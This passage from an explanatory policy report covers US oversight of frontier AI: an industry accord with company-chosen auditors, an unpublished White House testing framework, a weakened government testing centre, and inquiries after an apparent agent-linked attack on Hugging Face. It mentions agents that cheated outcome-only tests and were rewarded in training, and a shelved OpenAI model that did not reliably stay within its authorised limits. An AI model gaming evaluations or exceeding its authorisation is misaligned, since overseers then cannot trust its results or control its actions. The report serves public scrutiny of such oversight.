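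Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that the accord does not specify a common auditor or a testing method. A company can therefore choose an auditor that rarely finds fault. As with a safety test, an official can learn little from a clean report without knowing how often the auditor passes weak controls.

California plans to provide some of what the accord leaves out. Laws signed by Governor Gavin Newsom require a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models and to keep a register of AI auditors. LaCasse reports that the register is not due until 2029. It will let officials look up who did an audit, but it will not ensure that auditors are strict.

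Critics also object to the companies' control over what the public learns. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the controls do not appear to cover the wider AI industry and that some commentators doubt how strict and clear they are. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told AP that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the government will learn what they found only if the company tells it or officials obtain the reports another way.

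### The unpublished testing framework

The government also has its own plan for testing models. Trump's June order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. In early August, officials discussed frontier AI rules with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at a White House meeting. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy.

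More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework because legislators are trying to write rules for the same models.

The White House needs to hide its tests from attackers, but that does not justify hiding the whole procedure. It could say who tests a model, how long the testers have and what happens if they find a problem without revealing any test questions. It had shared some details with a few companies, which therefore knew more about the process than most legislators did.

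Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order, which provided for government scrutiny of frontier models, with the lighter approach of the September accord. The two can operate together. Under the order, government testers examine a model's hacking ability, while under the accord, companies check its alignment and hire someone to review their work. Unless the unpublished framework goes further than the order, officials have no alignment tests of their own to compare with the companies' results.

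### The government's testing centre

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, could provide that comparison, but AP reported in November that it was in poor condition. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has run it since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

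Wijk and colleagues estimate that their Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services in six days. OpenAI provided these free, but at that price, 25 investigations of the same size would use up CAISSI's $10 million annual budget before it paid any salaries. CAISSI helped test Fable 5's safeguards, so it can do useful work, but it would struggle to examine several companies' agents at once.

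Two former government officials told AP that officials at the centre now report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that three senior staff would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

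The move could help the president learn about a dangerous model sooner. Robodebt showed how much a warning can weaken as it passes between departments, and reporting directly to the White House removes some of those steps. The move might also bring the centre more money. Critics fear that staff who report to political advisers will soften unwelcome findings, or that the White House will suppress them. Regular publication would reduce this danger because outsiders could compare the centre's results with what officials say about them. Ending publication is therefore probably more harmful than changing the reporting lines.

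The centre also lacks an established method for testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations, told AP that earlier tests checked only the final answer, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Such a test would miss a serious mistake along the way and, like some of OpenAI's training, would give full marks to an agent that cheated. To measure alignment, government testers need the record of everything the agent did, and for an unreleased model only the developer has it.

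### Reports, subpoenas and private tests

At its first meeting in October, Trump's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The report will cover three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last area should include incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Sacks co-chairs the council, so some of the advice will come from someone who already advises Trump.

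The Force has 120 days to make its own recommendations, or until about 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement. The companies' minimum standards are due the day before, so the companies will have settled their first standards before the government finishes working out which risks matter most.

Investigators with legal powers may learn more than advisers can. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Force. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details of the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions. Such inquiries can uncover what a company did not disclose, but they usually begin after something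 has gone wrong.

OpenAI had much better evidence before its next planned release. In September it shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. An official would need this kind of result to estimate *p*, and the company had it before any customer used the model.

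OpenAI gave up a launch without a legal order, and supporters of self-policing can fairly cite that decision. But the company itself decided how much misbehaviour was too much, and weighed its own losses from waiting. Another developer with the same test results and less money might have released the model. The accord does not set a failure rate at which signatories must hold a model back.

OpenAI's caution also affects what officials see. Models that fail such tests may never reach the public, and released models run with safeguards that the agents in July did not have. A minister who uses a chatbot every day without trouble is seeing OpenAI's best-behaved systems, and cannot tell from this how the shelved model behaved in the company's tests.
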